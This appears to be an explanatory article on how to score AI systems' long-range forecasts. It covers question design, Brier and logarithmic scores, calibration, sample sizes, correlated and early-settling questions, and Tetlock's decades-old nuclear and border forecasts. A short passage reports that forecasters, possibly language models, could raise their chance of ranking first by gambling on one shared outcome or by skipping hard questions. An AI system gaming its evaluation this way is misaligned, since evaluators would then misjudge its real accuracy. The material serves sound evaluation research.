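# How to tell whether an AI system's long-range forecasts are accurate

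## What makes a long-range forecast checkable, and how it is scored

A long-range forecast is a claim about something ten years or more away. It is most useful as a probability, such as a 20% chance that a given country will have nuclear weapons by 2050. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now produce such probabilities on request for almost any subject. Nobody can score these forecasts until the date arrives, and even then only if the question was worded well at the start. The score also means little without a sensible scoring rule and something to compare it with.

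*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public test of AI forecasting that regularly adds new questions, includes one such question about the weather in northern France. In a set due on 21 July 2024, models had to estimate how likely it was that the average temperature at the Abbeville weather station would be higher on a given later day than on 21 July 2024. They had to answer for eight later days, ranging from a week later to 19 July 2034. The time between making a forecast and the date that settles it is the forecast's horizon, so the last answer has a horizon of ten years. The question file also included the latest known reading, 17.95 °C on 12 July, and the address of the data series that will supply the answer.

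For the January 2025 date, a probability near zero is safe because January is colder than July. The 2034 date falls in the same week of the year as the starting date, so the season makes no difference. The probability then depends on whether 21 July 2024 was warm or cool for the time of year, with a small increase for the warming climate. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60%. In July 2034, a program is supposed to fetch the new reading and record a 1 if it is higher or a 0 if it is not. The model's score will be 0.16 for a 1 or 0.36 for a 0, under a rule explained below.

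This plan will work only if, in 2034, the station still takes readings, the French weather service still publishes them, and someone still runs the program. When Karger and colleagues wrote their paper, they had funding to maintain the benchmark until mid-2027.

### What an AI forecaster is

Many of the models in that first round answered from memory, and others had a few news articles fetched by a separate program. Forecasting systems in 2026 have more parts. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, built one around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model starts with a probability of 50% and works in up to ten steps. At each step it searches the web, opens a page, pulls a data series or submits a final answer, and it rewrites a short record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and what it still needs to find out. The system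 repeats this five times from scratch because separate runs can disagree badly. On one question, about whether an online atlas would adopt the name "Gulf of America", the runs had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A program then averages the five answers and corrects the result to bring stated probabilities closer to observed frequencies, using a correction fitted to other questions with known outcomes.

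This design is now common. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, runs tournaments for such systems, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of its analyses, reports that 86% of the winners in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. Murphy fitted the final correction to questions that had settled within months, so it may not suit a forecast for 2050.

### What a question needs to survive for decades

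Whether a war, invention or political change happened as forecast is more open to dispute than a thermometer reading. The usual standard for wording such questions is the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer without asking what the question means. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that had horizons of up to 25 years. They had asked whether a country would "officially declare itself in possession of nuclear weapons", with at least one verifiable test explosion behind the declaration, rather than whether it would "go nuclear". This wording mattered for India, which had set off a device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear-armed state. Under a looser wording, a careful scorer could have marked India "yes" before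 the forecast period began. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that some of their criteria might still fail the test, and they checked how much their results changed when they recoded disputed outcomes.

Even a precisely worded question can't be scored if the data needed to settle it don't exist, and this can happen to questions due within months. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025, all due by the end of that year. An expert then settled a random 100 of them by hand and found three that had no valid answer because the necessary data did not exist. Two relied on sources that had never published the required figures, and the third failed because a US government shutdown had halted data collection. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically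 annulled about 8% of them.

Those losses occurred over weeks or months. If, for illustration, 2% of the remaining questions lost their data source each year, 18% would be gone after ten years and 40% after 25. The losses would probably not be random. A statistical office is most likely to stop publishing in a country where something drastic has happened, so the lost questions may include more than their share of surprises. A forecaster that expected few surprises would then look more accurate than it is.

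Definitions can also change while data are still being published. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, mentions a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, for which one of the two available sources counted only from age 15. Tying the question to a named publication partly solves this problem. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question and suggests asking instead about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That question is clearer, but it assumes that the report will still exist in 2050 and that its publisher will not have changed the scale, so a careful question writer would add a substitute source and say what happens if the method changes. Questions also need a rule for revised figures. Karger and colleagues use the latest available value, so a later correction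 can change an outcome.

Finally, someone must have the authority to decide the outcome. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat by 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling "regularly", and the two parties had to pick an arbiter after the fact. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* reserve the decision for the platform's administrators and generally rule out questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to settle. AI systems can do some of this work. Bosse and colleagues' automated system for settling questions made four errors on the 100 questions that an expert checked. It gave the wrong outcome for two and answered two that it should have annulled. A question due in 2050 should name an institution as arbiter and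 specify who would succeed it, since no particular person or AI model is likely to still be in service by then.

A forecast can become impossible to score if the source meant to settle it disappears. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which judges held typed conversations with a program and a person and tried to tell them apart. A program that fooled half the judges would have won a silver medal. In September 2021 Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), and the median forecast was July 2031. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* explains that the contest had already been held for the last time in 2019, in a format without judges. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in March 2025, so the forecasts can't be scored, even though the forecasters may have had sound views about AI progress. A better-known Metaculus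 question, on the arrival of "weakly general" AI, includes an equivalent of the silver medal among its four criteria, so whoever settles it must first decide what counts as equivalent now that the medal no longer exists.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Once a question has an outcome, the commonest mark is the Brier score. Write *f* for the stated probability and *x* for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

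Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores.

The logarithmic score is −ln(*f*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it does not, where *f* is the forecast probability. A 90% forecast therefore receives a penalty of 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not. The logarithmic and Brier scores usually give similar results for middling probabilities, but they diverge near zero, where many of the most important long-range questions fall. If one system gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and the catastrophe happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic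 scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of exactly 0% would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty.

Because the penalty is so severe, a single event can outweigh hundreds of other forecasts in the record. Tetlock and colleagues ran into this problem. Their forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero. To compute logarithmic scores at all, the researchers had to replace each zero with 1%.

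Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the forecaster believes *p* and reports *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²
= (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The reported forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest, at zero, when *f* = *p*. Other plausible-looking rules can reward false certainty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the probability was 30% would get the lowest expected penalty by saying 0%.

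The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the expected Brier score of a forecaster who knows the true probability exactly. For an event with a true chance of 30%, it is 0.21. A perfect forecaster on hard questions and a poor one on easy questions could therefore both score 0.21, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

To see where a score comes from, one sorts a forecaster's answers into groups by stated probability: all the 10% forecasts together, all the 20% forecasts, and so on. Let *N* be the total number of forecasts and *n*ₖ the number in group *k*, where the forecaster said *f*ₖ and the event happened in a share *x̄*ₖ of cases. Let *x̄* be the share of events that happened over the whole set, known as the base rate. The average Brier score then splits exactly into three parts:

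Brier = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *x̄*ₖ)² + *x̄*(1 − *x̄*) − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*x̄*ₖ − *x̄*)²

The first part is calibration error, the gap between the probabilities the forecaster gave and how often the events happened. The middle part is the uncertainty due to the base rate, which no forecaster can change. The last part is discrimination, often called resolution in the literature, which measures how well the forecaster separated events that were more likely than average from those that were less likely. It is subtracted because more discrimination improves the score.

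Suppose five imaginary forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 10 turn out "yes". The last two forecasters sort the questions equally well, since each picks out 20 as risky and those 20 include 8 of the 10 that turn out "yes".

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always says 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 |
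| Always says 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Says 40% for the risky 20, 2.5% for the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| Says 80% for the risky 20, 0% for the rest | 0.0325 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.10 |

The forecaster who always says 10% has perfect calibration because exactly 10% of the events happened, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the 100 events to prepare for. The last forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones fairly well, but its probabilities are so extreme that it scores no better than someone who says "never" every time. Correcting those probabilities would turn it into the forecaster one row up, which is why systems like Murphy's end with such a step. No such correction can help the forecaster who always says 10%, because it gives every event the same probability. Establishing either fault from real outcomes takes many settled questions, which are scarce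 at long range.

### Skill, and what to measure it against

Because easy questions produce good scores, a Brier score needs a partner: the score of some simple forecast on the same questions. Skill is the share of the simple forecast's error that the forecaster removes:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

In the table, the forecaster who says 40% and 2.5% has a skill of 25% against the base rate, because the forecaster's score of 0.0675 is three quarters of the base rate's 0.09. Measured against a constant forecast of 50%, the same answers have a skill of 73%.

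The choice of baseline can greatly change a skill score. On nuclear proliferation, Tetlock and colleagues report an average Brier score of 0.034 for specialists and 0.057 for other forecasters. Measured against 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, the two groups have skills of 86% and 77%, so expertise seems to add little. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.078 for the specialists' forecasts and 0.076 for the others'. Measured against those scores, the skills are 56% and 25%.

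This gap widens as events become rarer. If an event happens in 1% of cases, a program that always forecasts 0% has a Brier score of 0.01. Its skill is 96% against a coin-flip reference and slightly below zero against the base rate. Popular scales have the same problem. Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier). On this scale, always forecasting 50% scores 50 points, while always forecasting the base rate scores 70 points when one event in ten happens and 90 points when one in a hundred does.

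The choice of questions can also shift the base rate. Tetlock and colleagues limited their nuclear list to countries with a past or present weapons programme or an evident capacity to start one, plus sub-national groups. Five of the 42 forecast questions came out "yes" within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. If they had asked about some 200 states in both years, the same five events would have given a base rate near 1%, and a forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right about 99% of the time.

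The 12% reference figure dates from 2022. No forecaster could have used it in 1988, so matching it is harder than it sounds. Tetlock and colleagues therefore also scored a forecast of no change anywhere, which anyone could have made in 1988.

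## How many outcomes a verdict on calibration needs

Each question resolves to a single yes or no, so a good forecaster can score worse than a less accurate one through bad luck. Only a large number of resolved questions makes this unlikely. If the questions are independent, standard statistical methods give the number needed, which is often in the hundreds. Long-range questions depend on shared events such as wars, recessions and inventions, so a verdict requires more of them, and past a certain point adding questions stops helping.

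### Telling 70% from 60%

Suppose events of some kind truly have a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% every time and another says 60%. When the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07. When it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster loses 0.13. The average gain per question is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

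The two possible results lie 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation of the gain on one question is

0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092,

about nine times the gain itself. Over *n* independent questions the average gain stays at 0.01, while its standard deviation shrinks to 0.092/√*n*.

A test at the 5% level wrongly declares two equally good forecasters different 5% of the time. To pass it, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard deviations out. So

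0.01 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.092/√*n*, which gives *n* ≈ 660.

The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the forecasts. The test needs about 165 questions if the second forecaster says 50%, but about 2,600 if it says 65%.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives the mean and variance of the gap in score between any two forecasters. When the true chance is 50%, a forecaster who says 60% still beats a perfect one 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. MacKay had won a tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, and concluded that the victory was probably luck. Bosse (2023), in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, found by simulation that a forecaster whose probabilities were wrong by 6.5 percentage points on average beat a perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question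 tournaments.

Checking one forecaster's calibration takes fewer questions than ranking two forecasters, because the gap to detect is larger. If a forecaster says 70% and the true chance is 60%, about 170 questions are enough to detect the ten-point error at the same significance level and power. In the ranking example, the true chance is 70%, and the forecaster who says 70% scores better whenever more than 65% of the events happen, a margin of only five points. The 170 questions for the calibration check must all fall in the same group of forecasts, however. Checking ten such groups, from near 0% to near 100%, could take well over a thousand questions.

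Even hundreds of questions may not settle which of two forecasting systems is better. On 500 of their automatically written questions, Bosse and colleagues compared a system with a version that first broke each question into three to five smaller ones. The second version scored 0.132 and the first 0.141 (lower is better). The researchers then drew 500 questions at random from the set 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and the second version won in 94.4% of the draws. They call the improvement significant, but a two-sided test at the 5% level would require about 97.5%. On the full set of 1,499 questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5 by a wider margin, 0.134 to 0.149, and won in every draw.

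### When one event settles many questions

All these numbers apply only if the questions are independent. A large war between 2026 and 2036 would change the answers to questions about trade, oil prices, elections and refugees, and a forecaster who didn't predict it would be wrong about all of them for the same reason.

Let *r* be the average correlation between the score gaps on two questions, and σ² the variance of the gap on one. The sum of *n* gaps has variance *n*σ² from the questions themselves plus *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average, (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). That is the variance that a smaller number of independent questions would produce, called the effective sample size:

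*n*ₑ = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As *n* grows, *n*ₑ approaches 1/*r* and goes no higher.

| Questions asked | *r* = 0.001 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 17 |
| 660 | 398 | 87 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 20 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

With a correlation of only 0.01, then, even an unlimited number of questions provides no more information than 100 independent ones, which is too little for the test that needed 660.

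Fairly mild shocks produce correlations of this size. Suppose a war has a one-in-five chance of breaking out and would raise the probability of each of many events from 20% to 30%. The correlation between any two of the outcomes is then about 0.009. If the war would raise each probability to 40%, the correlation is 0.035 and the cap falls to about 28. Correlation does less damage when two forecasters disagree in different directions on different questions, because a war then improves each forecaster's score on some questions and worsens it on others. It does the most damage when one forecaster is generally more pessimistic than the other, which is a common way to disagree about the long run.

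Karger and colleagues assumed in their significance tests that questions were independent, and they acknowledge that this may overstate their confidence in differences between models. They are somewhat reassured by the variety of their sources, but varied sources can still contribute uneven numbers of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a breakdown of 6,402 questions from that benchmark, of which 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates.

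Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared sources on ordinary AI benchmarks. One benchmark consists of school mathematics problems made by filling in templates with different details. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

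Qiu also tried to estimate the extra uncertainty from the test sample alone, by resampling whole sources. On a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software projects, this worked badly when the sample covered few projects. The 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time for 40 tasks from two projects, and never for 40 tasks from one project. Forecasts that all fall due in the same decade are like tasks from one project. They share a single history, so their scores can't be used to calculate how much the scores would have differed under another history. Qiu's remedy was to estimate the correlation from earlier results. For ten-year forecasts, that would require results from earlier decades, few of which have suitable forecasts.

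### Why yearly ten-year forecasts overlap

Starting a new ten-year forecast every year can get more results from past data. Fifty years of data contain five ten-year periods laid end to end, or 41 if a new one begins each January. But neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years, so their outcomes mostly repeat each other.

As a simple case, suppose a quantity changes each year by an independent random amount that follows a bell curve, and each question asks whether its ten-year change was above the median. The 41 overlapping questions then carry about as much information as six independent ones, so using 41 periods instead of five adds the equivalent of about one question.

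Treating such overlapping results as separate makes chance differences look real. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) reports experiments with programs that classify sensor recordings. When successive stretches of a recording overlapped by 75%, the number of test cases rose almost fourfold, but the information in them less than doubled. A statistical test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time raised one 16.9% of the time. Ten-year periods that begin a year apart overlap even more, by 90%.

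### How correlated questions reward a gamble

Correlation also changes which forecaster is likely to rank first. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin. Every later flip in a series has a two-thirds chance of heads if the hidden coin landed heads, and a one-third chance if it landed tails. An honest forecaster who doesn't know how the hidden coin landed gives each later flip a 50% chance of heads. A second forecaster bets that it landed heads and always says two-thirds, and a third bets on tails and always says one-third.

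The honest forecaster's logarithmic penalty is 0.69 per flip in either case. A gambler's expected penalty is 0.64 per flip after guessing the hidden coin correctly and 0.87 after guessing it wrongly, an average of 0.75. Gambling is therefore worse on average, and the scoring rule is still proper. But in a long series, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly finish first and the honest forecaster second.

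In real forecasting, the hidden coin might be an election or a war. A system asked in September 2024 about American policy in 2025 could improve its chance of ranking first by assuming that one candidate would win and basing every answer on that. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. They leave open whether language models do this. The same effect can arise without intent. If a developer tests 50 systems and keeps the one with the best score, it will tend to be one whose unjustified certainty happened to match events.

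One remedy is to repeat the test over separate periods with different starting dates, so that the same election or war does not dominate every result. A gambler with an even chance of winning in each period has a 1-in-32 chance of winning five in a row. For ten-year forecasts, though, five separate periods take 50 years.

Every system should also have to answer the same questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster ranked by average Brier score can gain by skipping hard questions. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by forecasting any event whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly.

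### Events that have not happened yet

Many of the long-range events people most want to forecast, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic worse than any on record, have low probabilities. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

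because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A hundred trials without the event thus leave a 95% upper bound of about 3%.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If we treat the years from 1946 to 2025 as 80 independent trials with the same risk, the 95% upper confidence bound on that risk is about 3.7% a year, or 31% over a decade. Forecasts of a 25% chance and a 1% chance of nuclear use in the next ten years are both below that bound. The record favours the lower forecast but cannot rule out the higher one, and the true risk may also have changed.

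The same problem affects sets of different questions. Suppose one system gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. The chance that none of them happens is 37% under the first system's forecasts and 90% under the second's. If none happens, the evidence favours the second system by a factor of about 2.5, which is weak support for a tenfold difference in risk.

A clean record is even weaker evidence of low risk when events are correlated. If disasters tend to come together, more of the possible histories contain none, so a run of years without one is less surprising even if the average risk is high. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the correction for safety tests on chatbots, where many prompts are variants of one another. With groups of 25 trials and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of trials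 is about 29% of the actual number. A hundred clean trials would then support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10% instead of 3%. This correction is approximate, and with very few groups it depends heavily on a correlation that nobody can measure well.

### Questions that settle early

A question such as "Will a given volcano erupt within ten years?" can resolve "yes" next week, but it can't resolve "no" until the ten years are over. Anyone who scores only the questions resolved so far therefore mostly sees events that happened early.

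Take 100 such questions, each rightly given a 20% chance. Suppose the hazard, the yearly chance of an event that has not yet happened, is constant. After two years the share of events that have happened is

1 − 0.8^(2/10) ≈ 4.4%,

or about four of the 100. All four are "yes" answers to which the forecaster gave 20%, so each has a Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The other 96 are still open and have no score. A perfect forecaster, whose expected score over the full ten years is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, now has an average of 0.64 and appears to have badly underestimated the risk. For questions that can only fail early, such as whether a government will last ten years, the error runs the other way.

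In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) found the effect in real data from Metaculus. Of the 2,018 questions that had settled when Lehmann collected the data in August 2024, 35 were not due until later. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The share of such questions would be far larger at long range. Lehmann gives the example of the 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. The forecasts run until 2038, and it would be unfair to count Ridgecrest as a failure while leaving out the areas where no such earthquake has happened yet.

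Early marking can also change what forecasters say. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows mathematically that a forecaster who values early rewards more than late ones does best by overstating the chance of an event that can happen early, even under a proper scoring rule. The paper also compares forecasts by 202 active Metaculus users. The average forecast was close to 70% for events with fixed dates that happened 70% of the time, but 79% for equally likely events that could happen early. Forecasts were too low on a small number of questions worded so that an early event meant "no", which fits the incentive better than another possible explanation, a psychological bias about sudden events. An AI system could learn the same habit without preferring early rewards if its developer tunes it on whatever has settled so far, because early events will dominate its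 training.

### Correcting for early settlement

The simplest correction is to fix the scoring dates in advance and leave every question out of the score until its date arrives, even if the event has already happened. Hoga and Lehmann consider this the best choice for most purposes. They also discuss larger rewards for late results and adjusting forecasts afterwards, but both, unlike fixed dates, require knowing how strongly each forecaster favours early rewards. A question about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, for instance, could ask whether it will have happened by each of several dates, with each date scored separately. However, a question with only a ten-year date adds nothing to the score for ten years.

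An analyst who can't wait can score the part of the forecast that is already due. If the hazard is constant, a 20% chance in ten years implies a 4.4% chance in two, so the analyst scores all 100 questions against 4.4%, including the 96 where nothing has happened. A perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.042, the right value for events that rare. This works only if the risk is spread evenly. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of a crewed Mars landing within ten years may put nearly all of it in the last three, and scoring that forecast against 4.4% after two years would make it look too high. Lehmann therefore recommends collecting a probability for each year at the start, which takes an AI system very little extra work.

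*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) sets out the mathematics of this kind of score. It is the ordinary Brier score up to the date observation stops, and zero after that whatever the forecast was. Two years of results therefore can't test the ten-year probabilities, and they test the two-year ones only weakly. If each of the 100 events has a 20% chance of happening over the decade, there is about an 18% chance that two or fewer will happen in the first two years. Two is also the number one would expect by then if each event had only a 10% chance over the decade.

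The last method comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last when some are still alive or running at the end of a study. The method needs questions of different ages. Suppose an archive holds 200 questions, each about an event correctly given a 20% chance of happening within ten years. Half the questions date from twelve years ago and half from two years ago. Among the older hundred, 20 events happened within the ten years, about 4.4 of them in the first two. Among the newer hundred, about 4.4 events have happened and the other questions are still open. The average Brier score over all settled questions is 0.18 instead of 0.16, because the only newer questions that have settled are those where the event happened.

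The correction gives each result a weight equal to one divided by the share of questions followed long enough to reveal it. Both halves of the archive reveal events from the first two years, so those 8.7 events count once. Only the older half reveals the 15.6 later events and the 80 "no" answers, so each of these counts twice. The weighted total is 40 events and 160 non-events, and the score is

(40 × 0.64 + 160 × 0.04) ÷ 200 = 0.16.

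*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) gives the general proof that the expected weighted score equals the score with complete results. The proof requires that how long a question has been followed be unrelated to how likely its event is. That condition fails if the older questions in an archive are about nuclear proliferation and the newer ones are about AI. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes a simulation in which the two were related and a wrong forecast scored better than the true probabilities. The method also needs some questions that have been followed for their full term, because calculating the weights involves dividing by the share of such questions. No language model in use in 2026 existed in 2016, so for these models' own ten-year forecasts that share is zero and the weights would require dividing by zero.

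## Forecasts old enough to be marked

People and numerical models, unlike language models, have made many ten-year forecasts whose target dates have passed. The most careful record of human forecasts runs to 25 years and covers the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to borders. Records of technology forecasts go back to the 1960s, and climate scientists have published projections since about 1970. Accuracy in these records varies widely by subject and depends heavily on the rule for what counts as a success.

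### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

In the 1980s and 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts, mostly for one to five years ahead. As a sideline, he asked a few of them to look 10 and 25 years ahead. He and his colleagues scored these long-range forecasts in 2022.

Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. The 34 people who took part in 1997 included 11 such specialists and nine specialists in secession and border disputes. Participants in both years estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about borders, some on whether a secessionist movement would break away from a country and others on whether two neighbours would change their boundary by force or agreement.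 Most people spent about an hour on the nuclear questions and slightly longer on the border questions.

The table gives the base rates and the average Brier scores.

| Subject and horizon | Base rate | Always forecasting the base rate | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
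| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists did better overall than the other forecasters, scoring 0.034 against 0.057. But on borders, the specialists scored 0.097 over all three horizons and the others 0.092, a difference well within the range of chance.

The nuclear specialists were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, the specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, slightly worse than the others' 41% and 14%. Tetlock and colleagues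 think one plausible reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has an equally good theory of why countries break up.

Errors grew with the horizon on both subjects, by about 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year on borders. Part of this growth would have happened even if the forecasters had been equally skilled at every horizon, because more borders change in 25 years than in five, and questions become harder to score well on as the base rate approaches 50%. The base-rate column shows the size of this effect. On borders it rose by 0.08 between 5 and 25 years, while the forecasters' own error rose by 0.09. Their skill against the base rate fell from about a third to roughly an eighth.

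The nuclear specialists, by contrast, had no measurable skill at five years, but their 25-year forecasts had about half the base rate's error. But the five-year figure is based on a single event, Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998.

The longer horizons also had few events. The five "yes" answers in the nuclear set come from only three events, because both groups answered questions about Pakistan and North Korea. The third event was India's tests, which helped provoke Pakistan's in the same month. The nine border changes also overlap, with three involving Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia. Tetlock and colleagues treated 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as independent when they tested the nuclear specialists' lead over the others, and found a less than 0.1% probability that chance would produce a gap that large. With so few separate events, the true uncertainty is much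 greater.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which Tetlock and colleagues point out. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, so the results are weak evidence about long-range forecasting in general. The answer scale was also so coarse that 65% of the answers were zero. When some forecasters complained that they couldn't express small risks, the researchers told them to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. The data therefore can't show whether these forecasters could tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk, a difference that matters a great deal for rare disasters.

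Averaging several people's forecasts helped at every horizon, and most at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people disagree at five or ten years partly because they know different things, and at 25 years mostly because of random error, which averaging removes. The researchers also fitted curves to the scores and extended them to 100 years. On those curves, soon after 50 years, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50%, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts stay better than that for the whole century. But each curve is based on only three horizons, and always saying 50% is easy to beat when events are this rare.

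### How the scores would change under another history

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether the nuclear specialists had just been lucky. They rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022, which they considered the only alternative that was reasonably plausible. The specialists' lead grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In a more extreme scenario where Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired them, the lead shrank to 0.36. They rescored the border forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had all become independent, and the specialists still did no better than the others.

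The forecasts of nuclear war were different. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave it an average probability of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, and the others gave it 13% and 18%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists have the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had started by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. The ranking therefore depends entirely on whether one event happened. Both groups put the chance of nuclear war at about 30% by 2047 and about 40% by 2097, so even knowing reliably which group is better would not change the estimate for those dates.

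The study also offers some evidence on whether people who reason consistently about risk are more accurate. If a risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years implies a 41% chance over 25. The forecasters' answers for 10 and 25 years differed by an average of eight percentage points from what their five-year answers implied. Most of those who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods.

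Tetlock and colleagues found that the nuclear specialists came closest to the implied values and had the best scores, and they conclude that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference in consistency between specialists and others was not statistically significant (p = 0.31), and comparing two groups can't show whether the more consistent people within each group did better.

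The test also assumes that risk is constant, but real risks often change over time. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away" from a bomb. Someone who believed that should have given a low probability of a bomb within five years and a much higher one within ten, which the test would count as inconsistent. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, nine years after the forecast.

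### Why most older exercises teach little

Tetlock's forecasts are unusual because they came with probabilities and clear rules for settling them. In 2019, on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser looked for other collections of long-range forecasts and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to mark. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others were clear enough, but nobody had collected the data needed to check them.

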